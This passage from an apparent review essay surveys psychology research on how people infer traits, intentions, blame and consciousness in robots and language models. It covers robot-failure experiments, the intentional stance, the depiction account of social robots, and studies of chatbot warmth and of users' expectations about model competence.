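None of this required people to think that Robovie had a creative personality or feelings. In an earlier study, Gary had 24 adults design a garden with Robovie, then divide ten points between themselves and the robot on several questions. The median participant gave Robovie five points for the credit it deserved but only two for creativity. In another study, with 48 adults, people were more willing to say that Robovie was in an unfair situation if they believed its behaviour was its own, but they also said that it could not experience unfairness.

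### Dropping a giraffe and throwing it away

People often judge a failure by whether the person could have done better. According to Weiner's theory of social conduct, people respond with sympathy and help when someone fails for lack of ability, and with blame and anger when someone fails for lack of effort. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, tested this with videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, failing at seven tasks. In one task, NAO tried to put a toy giraffe in a box. Half of the 63 participants saw it drop the giraffe on the way, and the other half saw it hold the giraffe securely and then throw it aside.

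Participants attributed more agency to the robot that threw the toy away (2.80 against 2.12 on a five-point scale). They also blamed it more, though both ratings were low (2.04 against 1.55), and were more disappointed in it. But they were not significantly angrier with it, and they were about as willing to help it or let it try again. Participants drew the distinction Weiner describes, but did not show most of the reactions that usually go with it.

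Van der Woerdt and Haselager point out that a robot that throws a toy giraffe is less predictable than one that drops it, and that people tend to see a mind behind surprising behaviour. When they controlled for how predictable the robot had seemed, the difference in perceived agency shrank and the difference in blame disappeared. Throwing a toy across the room also looks more like defiance than laziness, so the videos may not have tested lack of effort. No video showed a person doing the same thing, so the study cannot show how much less anger the robot provoked than a person would have.

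A robot's appearance may affect blame too. Van der Woerdt and Haselager describe experiments by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which participants judged drawings of a person, a humanoid robot and a mechanical-looking robot facing a moral dilemma. Participants blamed the humanoid robot about as much as the person for a decision that broke a social norm, but blamed the mechanical one much less. In another study, by Peter Kahn and colleagues, a robot wrongly told people they had not done well enough to win $20, and 65% of them held it morally accountable to some degree. Blaming a robot for one decision is different from judging its character, since a person can blame a careful friend for a single careless act.

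### Whose fault is it when the team loses?

People who work with a machine can blame it to protect their own reputation, without forming any view of what the machine is like. Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds found in 2006 that when a robot was more autonomous, people blamed it more, and themselves and other participants less, but did not give it more credit for successes. Van der Woerdt and Haselager note a similar pattern with computers, which people blame for a lost game while taking the credit for a win. They attribute this to people's wish to look good.

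That pattern does not always appear. Jia, Wu and Sundar, in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?* (2022), sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a smartphone app as their teammate. They told each student, regardless of performance, that the team had come either first or 68th out of 74. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much control they claimed for themselves or how deliberately they thought the app had acted. With so few students, though, the study was likely to detect only a large effect.

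Success can also affect what people think of a machine's character. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reanalysed two experiments in which people searched dangerous buildings with a simulated robot. The robot entered each building first and advised users whether to put on protective gear, and they decided whether to follow the advice. The researchers had scripted which recommendations would be right, so users of the same version of the robot had different results only because they made different choices.

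Users who made more correct choices judged the robot's character more favourably. In the first experiment, four more correct choices out of 24 went with a rating about half a point higher on a seven-point scale of benevolence, which included the statement "The robot is concerned about my welfare." Integrity ratings were also higher. Gurney and colleagues call this the fundamental attribution error, because users seem to have attributed the results of their own decisions to the robot's character.

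However, the evidence is correlational. A user who already thought the robot meant well might have paid more attention to its explanations and made better choices as a result. Gurney and colleagues controlled for how often each user followed the advice, but that does not rule this out. A good mood after winning could also raise the ratings without any reasoning about causes.

People can also learn something about a machine from its behaviour. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (2019), 200 people watched simulated robots that were either good or bad at a game and either took risks or avoided them. They rated the skilled robots as more capable (0.52 against 0.29 for the unskilled ones) and the risk-taking robots as fonder of risk. The researchers could check these judgements against the skill and attitude to risk they had programmed, which is not possible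 for judgements of what the robot Pepper believes about marijuana.

### Inferences about robots that nobody asked for

In all of these experiments, researchers asked people to rate the robot, so the questions may have prompted the judgements. No published experiment seems to have used false recognition or a similar memory task to test whether people spontaneously infer traits in robots or other AI systems.

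The closest work is *Judging Robot Ability* (Surdel, Bigman and colleagues, 2024). In its six studies, a total of 2,660 people played a competitive game with a robot. Their explicit ratings of its competence did not always match their implicit impressions, which the researchers inferred without asking for a rating. The game was meant to teach participants about the robot's abilities, so they may well have been trying to judge it.

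Other experiments show that people infer more about a robot than they see or hear. In *Selfhood-attribution in a social context*, participants watched small, vehicle-like robots. When a robot's movements suggested a single social quality, such as sensitivity to others, participants also rated it higher for learning, helping and other qualities that the researchers had not varied. In Science of Intelligence's *Friendly or hostile?*, people who heard that a robot had behaved helpfully or harmfully then saw matching emotions in its unchanged face. People form impressions of one another in similar ways, but the first study relied on questionnaires and the second concerned mental states, which may be temporary.

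Bigman, Surdel and Ferguson (2023), in *Trait attribution explains human–robot interactions*, argue that the same mechanisms of social cognition apply to robots as to people. A direct test of this would be fairly easy to run. Participants could memorise photographs of robots and people, each paired with a sentence such as "waited for the slowest child to catch up", and later say whether the word "patient" had appeared with each photograph. If the argument is right, they should falsely remember "patient" for robots as well. Telling some participants that an operator had controlled the robot would show whether they still attribute patience to it.

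## Do similar judgements of people and machines come from the same reasoning?

If people falsely remembered the word "patient" as often for robots as for people, that would show that they link traits to both, but not that they mean the same thing by the word. In Shechtman and Horowitz's study, students found blunt messages equally assertive whether they came from a program or another student. Some may have imagined a pushy partner, while others may have noticed only the commands.

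Nass and Moon believed that people follow social habits without thinking. Five other accounts explain in more detail how people infer a machine's character from its behaviour.

### Borrowing from what we know about people

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three causes to explain why people do this on some occasions and not on others. People know a great deal about people, and this knowledge comes to mind easily when something unfamiliar starts to act. They also want to understand and predict what is around them, and they want company.

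Suppose the station replaces its ticket clerk with a robot, which waits four seconds before it answers the passenger. She doesn't know why it pauses, but she knows what such a pause usually means in a human clerk, so she concludes that the robot is reluctant to help. On this account, she reasons about the robot as she would about the clerk. She would be more likely to do this if the robot were unpredictable or if she were lonely, and an engineer who knew that the robot was waiting for a server would be less likely to.

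There is some evidence that the need to predict affects how much people anthropomorphise things. Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez (2020), in *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism*, cite earlier work in which people anthropomorphised things more when they did not work as intended. Wykowska, Spatola and Marchesi (2023) asked 95 people to rate the humanoid robot iCub. Those who said they liked order rated the robot as more sociable, more lifelike and more in charge of its actions. Someone who likes order presumably wants the world to be predictable. But the researchers tested ten personality traits, and the results for order were only just statistically significant (p-values of about 0.02 to 0.04).

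People also seem to use their knowledge of humans where it probably doesn't fit. *The challenges of first-and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, by Sam Thellman and Maartje de Graaf, reports that people attribute beliefs about beliefs to robots, such as when someone may suppose that a robot thinks a customer thinks the shop is shut. However, robots arguably act only on beliefs about the things around them.

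The theory is better at predicting when people will anthropomorphise than what they will conclude. Explaining and predicting may also be separate needs. When Harris and colleagues showed people films of moving shapes, people anthropomorphised harmful shapes more than helpful ones in their explanations, but did the reverse in their predictions.

### A chess computer that wants to win

The philosopher Daniel Dennett starts from the idea that it is useful to treat a machine as if it had a mind. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) explains his view with his example of a person playing chess against a computer. She could try to predict its next move from the physical state of its circuits, as one can predict that a roof under heavy snow will collapse. Dennett calls this the physical stance, and it does not work here because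 the computer has too many parts. She could instead adopt the design stance and work through the program, but the best chess programs are too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

Someone predicting a computer's move in a game can work out which move would be best for a player who knows the rules and wants to win, and expect that one. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. The person treats the computer as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its position and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.

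Adopting the intentional stance toward a computer requires no mistaken belief about it. Datteri (2025) takes Dennett's view to imply that two people who attribute the same beliefs and desires to a robot will predict the same behaviour, even if only one thinks the robot really has them. So users who deny that a machine has a mind, as Nass's participants did, may still be adopting the intentional stance.

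Beliefs and desires are not traits. Every good chess program "wants" to win, so that desire doesn't distinguish one program from another. Traits become useful when programs play the same position differently. Dennett tells of a programmer who complained that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program stated such a rule. The programmer used the language of belief to describe a lasting tendency that an opponent could exploit. If Dennett is right, we should expect people to describe a machine mainly by its goals, and to mention its traits when the goals are not enough to predict what it will do.

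### Iago and the robot that carries drinks

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, ask why people talk to robots as though somebody were there when they know that robots are machines. They propose that people treat a robot as a depiction of somebody, as they would a puppet or a statue. Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can see a block of Carrara marble, a statue of a man, or David getting ready to fight Goliath. Similarly, someone facing a robot can think about the machinery, the figure it presents, or the character this figure depicts. People deal with the character, but they can turn their attention to the machine at any moment.

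Clark and Fischer describe three Danes meeting Smooth, a robot that carries drinks. When it said "Cheers!" in English, one woman raised her glass and said "Cheers" back, ignoring that Smooth has no arms and could not drink with her. Then she spoke to her companions in Danish while still looking at the robot, which would have been very impolite if Smooth had been a person. Her companions did not answer the robot.

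This account can explain why knowing about the programmer sometimes makes so little difference. Shakespeare wrote Iago's lines, but nobody thinks this makes Iago less treacherous. Horstmann and Krämer's participants found Pepper just as rude when a programmer had written its insults, yet they put most of the responsibility on the programmers. If they were rating a character, both answers make sense. Clark and Fischer argue that people keep track of both the character and the designers, makers and owners responsible for the robot.

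Clark and Fischer's evidence from interviews is less convincing. In a study by Peter Kahn and colleagues, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with the robot Robovie and then answered questions about it. Sixty percent said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that the feelings belong to the character and that the thing for sale is the machine. But dogs have feelings and people sell dogs, so a child could answer yes to both questions without imagining a character. When asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% would not say yes or no, and one called it "half living, half not". They may have seen Robovie as a new kind of thing, but most people of that age don't think of a puppet that way.

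Clark and Fischer published their article alongside replies from other researchers. Some objected that people absorbed in dealing with a robot treat it as a real agent. Others objected that general mental processes explain the same behaviour without a special process for depictions. *Who's there?* argues that people also depict social roles to one another, as when a waiter plays the part of a waiter. If so, depiction separates robots from people less sharply than it seems to. Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, argues that interactive technology blurs the line between the character and the prop that depicts it. Because an autonomous robot's jokes come from its own machinery rather than from a puppeteer, it is harder to say where the prop ends than it is with a puppet.

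### Habits for machines, and machines with nothing to hide

Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan (2020) argue that people have learned scripts for dealing with machines as well as with one another. The two kinds overlap a good deal. A passenger asks a question and waits for an answer whether she is speaking to a clerk or a voice assistant, so her behaviour can look the same although she learned it in two different ways.

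People do expect different things from machines, which supports this account. Levin (2011) asked adults to predict what a person, a computer and a robot would do. The adults expected the person to respond more to what an object was, and computer systems to respond more to its location or visible features. For example, someone with these expectations would predict that a person who always takes the toy duck will follow it to a new shelf, but that a machine will go back to the old shelf. If such expectations come from experience, they should differ between people who have used many machines and people who have used few.

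Edwards and Edwards suggest in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* that people treat a robot's program as its disposition. This could explain why their participants inferred more from the robot's assigned speech than from the person's. The participants may have thought about the programming and concluded that the robot could not have a private opinion.

Edwards and Edwards compare this with Snyder and Frankel's experiment, in which people who knew that the topic was sex thought a woman looked more anxious. In both cases, people use the situation to define the disposition instead of subtracting its influence from the behaviour. Edwards and Edwards ask whether people might be social psychologists about other people and behavioural psychologists about robots, taking a robot's attitude to be nothing more than a tendency to behave in a certain way.

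### Why did Ellis burn the cake?

If people reason differently about robots than about humans, they should also explain robots' actions differently. Thellman and colleagues showed 90 Swedish university students pictures and short descriptions of eight things that a character called Ellis did in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional each act was and then how plausible seven kinds of cause were, on seven-point scales.

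They thought the woman's and the robot's acts were about equally intentional overall (4.14 and 4.16). Most of their ratings of causes were similar too. Of the 12 statistically significant differences, nine concerned goals or dispositions. The Swedish word that the researchers used for "disposition" can also mean "personality trait", so this is close to a direct question about traits. The average ratings for five of the acts were:

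| Ellis ... | A goal caused it: woman | A goal caused it: robot | A trait caused it: woman | A trait caused it: robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mops the floor | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| makes a fantastic cake | 6.4 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| lies about having cooked the dinner | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| burns the cake | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| breaks a glass | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

The students found traits less plausible as causes of the robot's behaviour than of the woman's for all eight acts, and the difference was statistically significant for five. The average rating was 4.2 for the woman and 3.5 for the robot. Yet they were more willing to believe that the robot had a goal than that the woman did when the cake was burned or a glass was broken, although they still thought this unlikely. People know that humans are clumsy, but may assume that a robot was meant to do whatever it does.

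*Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots* (Zerka, 2023) also found that people judged acts that could have been accidents to be deliberate at least as readily when a robot performed them as when a human did. Zerka concludes that people think of the robot as "a deliberate, programmed machine". This result is hard to explain if people use only their knowledge of humans, because that knowledge includes a lot about accidents. It fits better with scripts for machines, or with the idea that a robot's program leaves no gap between the robot's traits and its behaviour.

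The two experiments asked different questions, which may explain why Thellman's students gave traits low ratings while Edwards and Edwards's participants drew stronger conclusions about the robot than about the person. Thellman's students judged whether a trait had *caused* an act. If being rude just means behaving rudely, then rudeness cannot explain the behaviour, and someone could call a robot very rude and still reject its rudeness as a cause. Thellman and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that the students may have been reluctant to use the word "personality" for a robot.

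Asking people to rate a list of causes may suggest explanations they would not have thought of. Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle (2019) avoided this problem by asking people to explain human and robot acts in their own words. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including beliefs and desires, but at somewhat different rates. This is good evidence that people don't talk about robots only in terms of wires and code. It is weaker evidence about what they believe, because people also say that Donald Duck is angry without believing he is real. A person adopting the intentional stance, a person describing a character and a person who believes in robot minds could all give the same explanation.

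### A mind that plans but feels little

Mind perception is judging which mental capacities another being has. Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner (2007) asked people about beings that ranged from a baby and a frog to God and a robot. As Clark and Fischer summarise the study, the answers fell along two dimensions. Experience covers capacities such as hunger, pain and fear, and agency covers capacities such as memory, self-control and morality. People gave the robot a moderate amount of agency and very little experience.

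People think robots lack some human mental capacities more than others. They grant a robot some memory and planning, but mostly do not think it can feel fear. If they used trait words literally, they should be more willing to call it careful, which requires memory and planning, than timid, which requires fear. But Horstmann and Krämer's participants rated the robot Pepper highly for sociability, which included warmth, when it praised them. They may have been describing only its words, or they may have seen more feeling in a robot that praised them than people see in one they only read about.

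A robot's behaviour can change how people describe it within minutes. Serena Marchesi, Agnieszka Wykowska and colleagues tested this with the child-sized robot iCub. According to Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind*, each participant watched three two-minute films of animals with the robot. In some experiments iCub greeted participants, asked their names, made eye contact and laughed at the funny scenes. In others it ignored them and beeped. Before and after the session, participants looked at 34 short picture stories about iCub and chose one of two captions for each. For a story in which iCub picked up a tool, the choices were that it "grasped the closest object" or that it "was fascinated by tool use".

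The American Psychological Association's *Human-like robots may be perceived as having mental states* reports three experiments with 119 participants in total. People who had met the friendly robot afterwards chose more of the captions that described mental states, while people who had met the beeping robot did not. The change therefore depended on how the robot behaved, and not only on spending a few minutes with it.

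The result does not strongly favour any one account. A robot that laughs makes knowledge about people easier to apply, as Epley and colleagues would expect, but it also depicts a livelier character and may be easier to predict by asking what it wants. The friendly version differed from the beeping one in its greeting, eye contact and sounds, so we cannot tell which of these mattered. Fascination with a tool may last only a minute, so participants who chose that caption had not necessarily inferred a trait.

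### Does the brain treat a pen as a person?

Brain imaging seems to offer a way to test whether the same judgement comes from the same process. Harris and Fiske (2008), in *The Brooms in Fantasia*, put 12 students in a scanner and gave them sentences about objects, such as "The pen rolled off the table." Kelley's three kinds of information accompanied the sentences, including whether other pens rolled off the table. The students then attributed the event to the pen, the table, the circumstances or a combination.

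The students attributed the event to the pen 71% of the time when hardly any other pen rolled off but this one rolled off every table and had almost always done so before. In McArthur's study, the same combination led people to attribute an act to the person. When almost all pens rolled off, the students still chose the pen 27% of the time. Harris and Fiske count this as well above chance, which they put at 12.5%, but chance would be 25% if the students were choosing among four answers.

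Someone who attributes what happened to a pen to something about the pen, perhaps its round shape, has followed Kelley's rules perfectly without supposing that the pen has a mind. The rules work for any object with lasting properties, so people could apply them to both a clerk and a chatbot and still think about the two very differently.

In an earlier study, Harris and colleagues had found that when participants inferred a person's disposition, there was activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which often becomes active when people think about other people's minds, and in the superior temporal sulcus, which responds to movement that looks purposeful. For objects, Harris and Fiske found activity in the superior temporal sulcus and the amygdala, which responds to emotionally important things, but not in the medial prefrontal cortex. They concluded that people use partly different brain systems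 to judge objects and people.

This conclusion depends on comparing two separate studies. The sentences about people described emotions, accomplishments and opinions, while the sentences about objects described rolling and falling, so the difference may come from the events. With 12 participants, a scan can also easily miss real activity. For judgements of a single object, amygdala activity peaked in the last five seconds of a 20-second display, but the students had all answered within seven seconds, so that activity cannot have produced their answers.

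Even clear activity in one brain area would not reveal what someone was thinking, because each area is active in many tasks. Suppose that the medial prefrontal cortex is active in 80% of tasks that involve thinking about minds and in 40% of those that do not. If both kinds of task seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing the activity should raise our estimate that someone is thinking about a mind from 50% to only about 67%, by the same calculation as for the assigned essay. The activity is some evidence, but weaker than a brightly coloured brain scan makes it seem.

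Yoon, Gutchess and colleagues (2006) used a better design, in which the same participants judged whether trait words applied to people and to brands while in a brain scanner. Judgements of people produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, while judgements of brands produced more in an area involved in processing objects. People can apparently use partly different mental processes to judge a friend "reliable" and to judge a make of car "reliable".

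The few studies of machines that interact with people have conflicting results. *fMRI of perspective taking with robots!* (Bownds, 2008) describes an experiment in which brain areas involved in thinking about minds became more active as the machine became more human-like. Thellman and colleagues cite a rock-paper-scissors experiment whose researchers concluded that artificial agents did not activate the areas involved in taking the intentional stance.

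Studying people with brain damage can show whether an area is necessary, which a scan cannot. In *Anthropomorphizing without Social Cues Requires the Basolateral Amygdala*, Waytz, Cacioppo and colleagues studied three people with rare damage to that area. The damage affected anthropomorphism when social cues such as a face were absent and people had to rely on what they already knew. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that anthropomorphism is not a single process. If so, people might use different processes to judge a robot with a face and a chatbot without one.

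### A test with a clerk, a robot and a puppet

All five accounts are consistent with people judging a robot to be curt when it acts curtly, so ratings of a single performance cannot distinguish between the accounts. They differ more in what they predict people will expect once something changes.

Researchers could show participants a film of an assistant called Robin giving curt answers to three travellers at a station's information desk. Robin would be a woman for one group, a robot for another, and a hand puppet worked by a hidden employee for a third, with the same words in each film. The researchers would tell all participants that the rail company had asked for short answers, then ask them to predict how many of the next ten travellers Robin would answer curtly.

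Some participants who saw the robot would learn that the company had changed its program overnight but kept its name, voice and face. Others would learn that it had kept the program but given the robot a new name, voice and face. Three of the accounts make different predictions about these changes:

| Account | New program, same character | Same program, new character |
|---|---|---|
| People reason about the robot as they would about a person | Some curtness remains | Curtness remains |
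| People judge a depicted character | Some curtness remains | Curtness mostly disappears |
| People equate the robot's behaviour with its disposition | Curtness disappears | Curtness remains |

The other groups would make these results easier to interpret. If participants expect the woman to stay slightly curt after the company withdraws its request, a similar answer for the robot would suggest that they reason about both alike. If they expect a new puppet worked by the same employee to have a new personality, and expect the robot to have one when it gets a new face, Clark and Fischer would have much better evidence than they do now.

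The other two accounts need different comparisons. To test the intentional stance, the researchers could tell some participants that Robin wants to keep the queue moving, and ask what will happen when nobody is waiting. People who reason from goals should expect more patience from both the woman and the robot. To test for scripts, the researchers could recruit people who work with robots and people who have never encountered one. If people have learned scripts for machines, the two groups should differ in what they expect of the robot but not of the woman.

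Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may not be able to report how they think about a robot, so asking participants whether they were pretending would be simpler but may not work. Predictions avoid some of this difficulty, because participants do not have to describe their own reasoning. The researchers should look at individual answers as well as averages. An average prediction of five curt replies out of ten could mean that everyone expects a moderately curt robot, or that half expect ten curt replies and half expect none. The second is a real possibility, because the three Danes who met Smooth reacted very differently from one another.

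## What do people infer about language models from talking to them?

Almost every machine in the experiments so far followed a script. The robot Pepper praised or insulted people regardless of their answers, and researchers had written the Desert Survival computer's replies in advance. A language model composes each reply to fit what the user has just typed. It can explain an earlier remark, apologise for a mistake or answer questions about itself. People learn much of what they know about one another from conversations like this.

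In the original politeness experiment, Nass and his colleagues kept the word "I" out of the computer's text so that it would not seem human. Modern chatbots use the word freely. Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, read 2,000 of ChatGPT's replies to ordinary users and replies to 100 prompts they had designed to bring out human-like behaviour. They sorted the behaviour they found into 17 kinds, including apologies, expressions of sympathy and remarks about the model's own thinking. They interpreted the replies broadly, counting even "I see" as a reference to having a body. They chose half of the 2,000 replies because they contained words such as "I" and "you", so the sample can't show how common such language is.

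When Karami and colleagues asked the models directly about their inner life, the models often denied having feelings. But a typical denial, "I don't have feelings or relationships the way humans do", is a fluent first-person sentence, so the user gets conflicting cues.

### Warmth, competence and seeming human

Psychologists often describe impressions of people in terms of warmth (friendliness and good intentions) and competence (skill and efficiency). In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied both traits in a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Each of the 115 participants, mostly students, talked with the chatbot about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

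For 58 participants, instructions that they could not see told the model to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth, and minimal, medium or maximal competence, which made nine versions. For the other 57, the instructions varied two kinds of empathy in the same way. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone thinks or wants, and affective empathy is sharing their feelings. Each participant dealt with every version twice, which gave more than 2,000 interactions, and rated each version on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the ratings rose between the minimal and maximal versions:

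| What the instructions increased | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Competence | No significant change | 2.31 | 3.02 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, and competence made people trust it. Most of the change came between the minimal and medium versions. For example, medium warmth produced ratings of human-likeness about a point higher than minimal warmth did, and maximal warmth added little more.

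Instructions about one trait also changed impressions of others. The most competent versions seemed 0.86 points warmer than the least competent ones, although the instructions about warmth were the same. Perhaps people find useful answers friendlier. The results for cognitive empathy are harder to interpret, because the instructions about it raised perceived competence by 0.80 points and perceived cognitive empathy by only 0.31. Participants may have trusted these versions because they gave better answers.

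Kadambi and colleagues also write that a friendly but incompetent chatbot seemed less human, but their test of whether the effect of warmth depended on competence was not significant (p = 0.154).

One interpretation of the chatbot experiment is that people judge how human a machine is with the same thinking they use for other people, but the experiment cannot test this because nobody rated a human partner. One result points to a difference. In research on social groups, people tend to dehumanise those they see as lacking both warmth and competence, but here competence made no detectable difference to how human the chatbot seemed. People may expect any computer to be competent, in which case competence would not make one seem like a person.

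Each participant used all nine versions, so they may have rated a version as cold only because the one before it was effusive. Topic also affected the ratings. Among participants in the warmth and competence group, those who discussed healthy living or relationships rated the chatbot 4.09 for human-likeness, compared with 3.32 among those who discussed biology or history. The researchers had assigned the topics, so participants seem to have inferred a trait from behaviour that the situation constrained, but the model probably also wrote more personally about relationships than about biology.

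All the versions ran on the same model, but their warmth ratings differed by almost three points depending on the instructions. Participants didn't know about the instructions, so they couldn't allow for them. In a counterpart to the Castro experiment, researchers would tell half the participants that a company had ordered the chatbot to be friendly, and see whether they still rated it as warm.

### Does a warm chatbot seem conscious?

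A user can call a chatbot warm without believing that it has feelings or any other conscious experience. A trait is supposed to help her predict how the chatbot will treat her in future, and knowing whether it is conscious would not tell her that.

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 Americans about whether ChatGPT is conscious for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). According to the University of Waterloo, two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. Talking to it may have persuaded them, but people who already thought it was conscious may also have used it more.

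"Some degree" can mean very little. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, another sample of Americans rated language models on emotional capacities, including self-awareness and free will, from 1 to 7, and the average was only 1.75. If a third of people answered 1 and the rest answered 2, the average would be 1.67, even though two-thirds had granted the model something. The two studies asked different questions, but it could easily be true that most people attribute some inner life to language models, but very little.

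*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey about dialogues with language models, in which expressing emotion and reflecting on its own thinking made a model seem more conscious than appearing knowledgeable did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such reflection, and reports that autobiographical remarks have a similar effect. But the same cue made a model seem more conscious to some people and less conscious to others.

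A person who says "I might be wrong" seems modest. The listener already assumes that the person is conscious, so she learns only about the person's modesty. When a chatbot says the same words, they can affect both how modest and how conscious she thinks it is. A researcher who asks only how human the chatbot seems cannot separate the two judgements.

People who know how the technology works can still infer that a language model is sentient. In 2022 a Google engineer concluded that LaMDA, a conversational system the company was developing, was sentient, because it seemed able to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google and other scientists rejected the claim.

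Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) point out in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that believing a model has experiences also differs from thinking it intelligent. In their preregistered experiment, as summarised in *The Embodied Hijack*, the two beliefs were related differently to how much people trusted a model's advice. This fits the results of Kadambi and colleagues, who found that a chatbot seemed more human but no more trustworthy when it shared the user's feelings.

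### Introducing a language model as a companion

People learn about language models from companies, journalists and friends, as well as from talking to them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions affect people's beliefs about the models. In November 2024 they randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The three videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data. Participants then rated the extent to which language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

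People who had watched the companion video rated language models' cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering, at an average of 5.00 out of 7, compared with 4.47 in the other groups. They rated emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62, so even they mostly doubted that the models had emotions. Every group's average for bodily capacities was close to the minimum of 1, so the video didn't persuade people that language models are like humans in every way.

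The video described models as having intentions, so some participants may have been repeating it. But the difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video mentioned, and it appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants. Opinions about language models can evidently shift quite quickly. In the nine months between the two experiments, average ratings of cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 on the ten capacities that both experiments measured, even though the models were improving.

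Thinking more highly of a model's mind did not make people trust it more. Viewers of the companion video had less trust in what models write than viewers of the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). In the second experiment, participants also answered eight obscure factual questions, such as whether divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from a fictitious model called Theta. They agreed with Theta about 75% of the time, and which video they had watched made no significant difference overall. However, half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, and viewers of the machine video agreed with only 57% of these, compared with 62% for participants as a whole.

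Using Theta's answers also changed what some people thought of language models. Among viewers of the companion video, those who had already worked through the questions rated cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 among those who had not. Viewers of the tool video showed a similar difference (4.79 against 5.33), but the difference across all the groups together was not statistically significant. Using a model's answers may therefore weaken the impression that some descriptions leave. Everyone saw the same mixture of consistent and contradictory answers, so the experiment cannot show which feature of the answers lowered the ratings.

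### If it can do economics, can it do arithmetic?

Users can check a model's competence more easily than its warmth or its feelings, because they can ask it a question and see whether the answer is right. They cannot ask it everything, so they use the answers they have seen to guess how it would do on other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalisation function and write it as:

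b(x | x′, f)

The human generalization function describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly, given how it answered another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* reports an experiment to measure it. People estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and then estimated the first likelihood again. The dataset contains 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

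For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one did not change people's minds about how it would do on the other. For example, few people would change their minds about a model's arithmetic after seeing it answer a question about a television comedy. When people did change their minds, they did so fairly consistently, and more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. A small language model trained on the judgements could predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that did not, it would pick the one that did about 81% of the time.

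The inferences were sensible but could still be wrong. One question described a household that has an income of $10,000, spends $8,000, and saves $10 of every extra $100 it receives. A tempting mistake is to say that it spends 80% of any extra income, because that is the share it spends now, when it actually spends 90%. Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, answered the question correctly. People who saw this became more confident that it could also work out:

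((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

The first bracket is 8 − 5 = 3, the second is 1 − 7 = −6, and the answer is −3. Llama 2 got it wrong. It would have been reasonable to expect a student who answered the economics question to get the sum right, because people usually learn to add negative numbers long before they study economics. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text and doesn't necessarily master the subjects in that order.

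This can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues measure a model's performance in use as:

performance = Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here *h* is the share of the user's questions to the model that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. They imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Suppose a user notices the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it is right every time. She then sees the second model solve an advanced problem, concludes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The second model is right only 67% of the time, although it can answer everything the first can and more.

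Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using their predictions of what people would believe. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, it fitted worst, with a score of 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, fitted best, with 0.392. But in that setting the score depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in wrong answers, and the difference between GPT-4 and Alpaca amounts to only one or two percentage points of confidence. The difference may also arise simply because people have more reason to be confident in a model that gives more correct answers, including on the questions it gets wrong.

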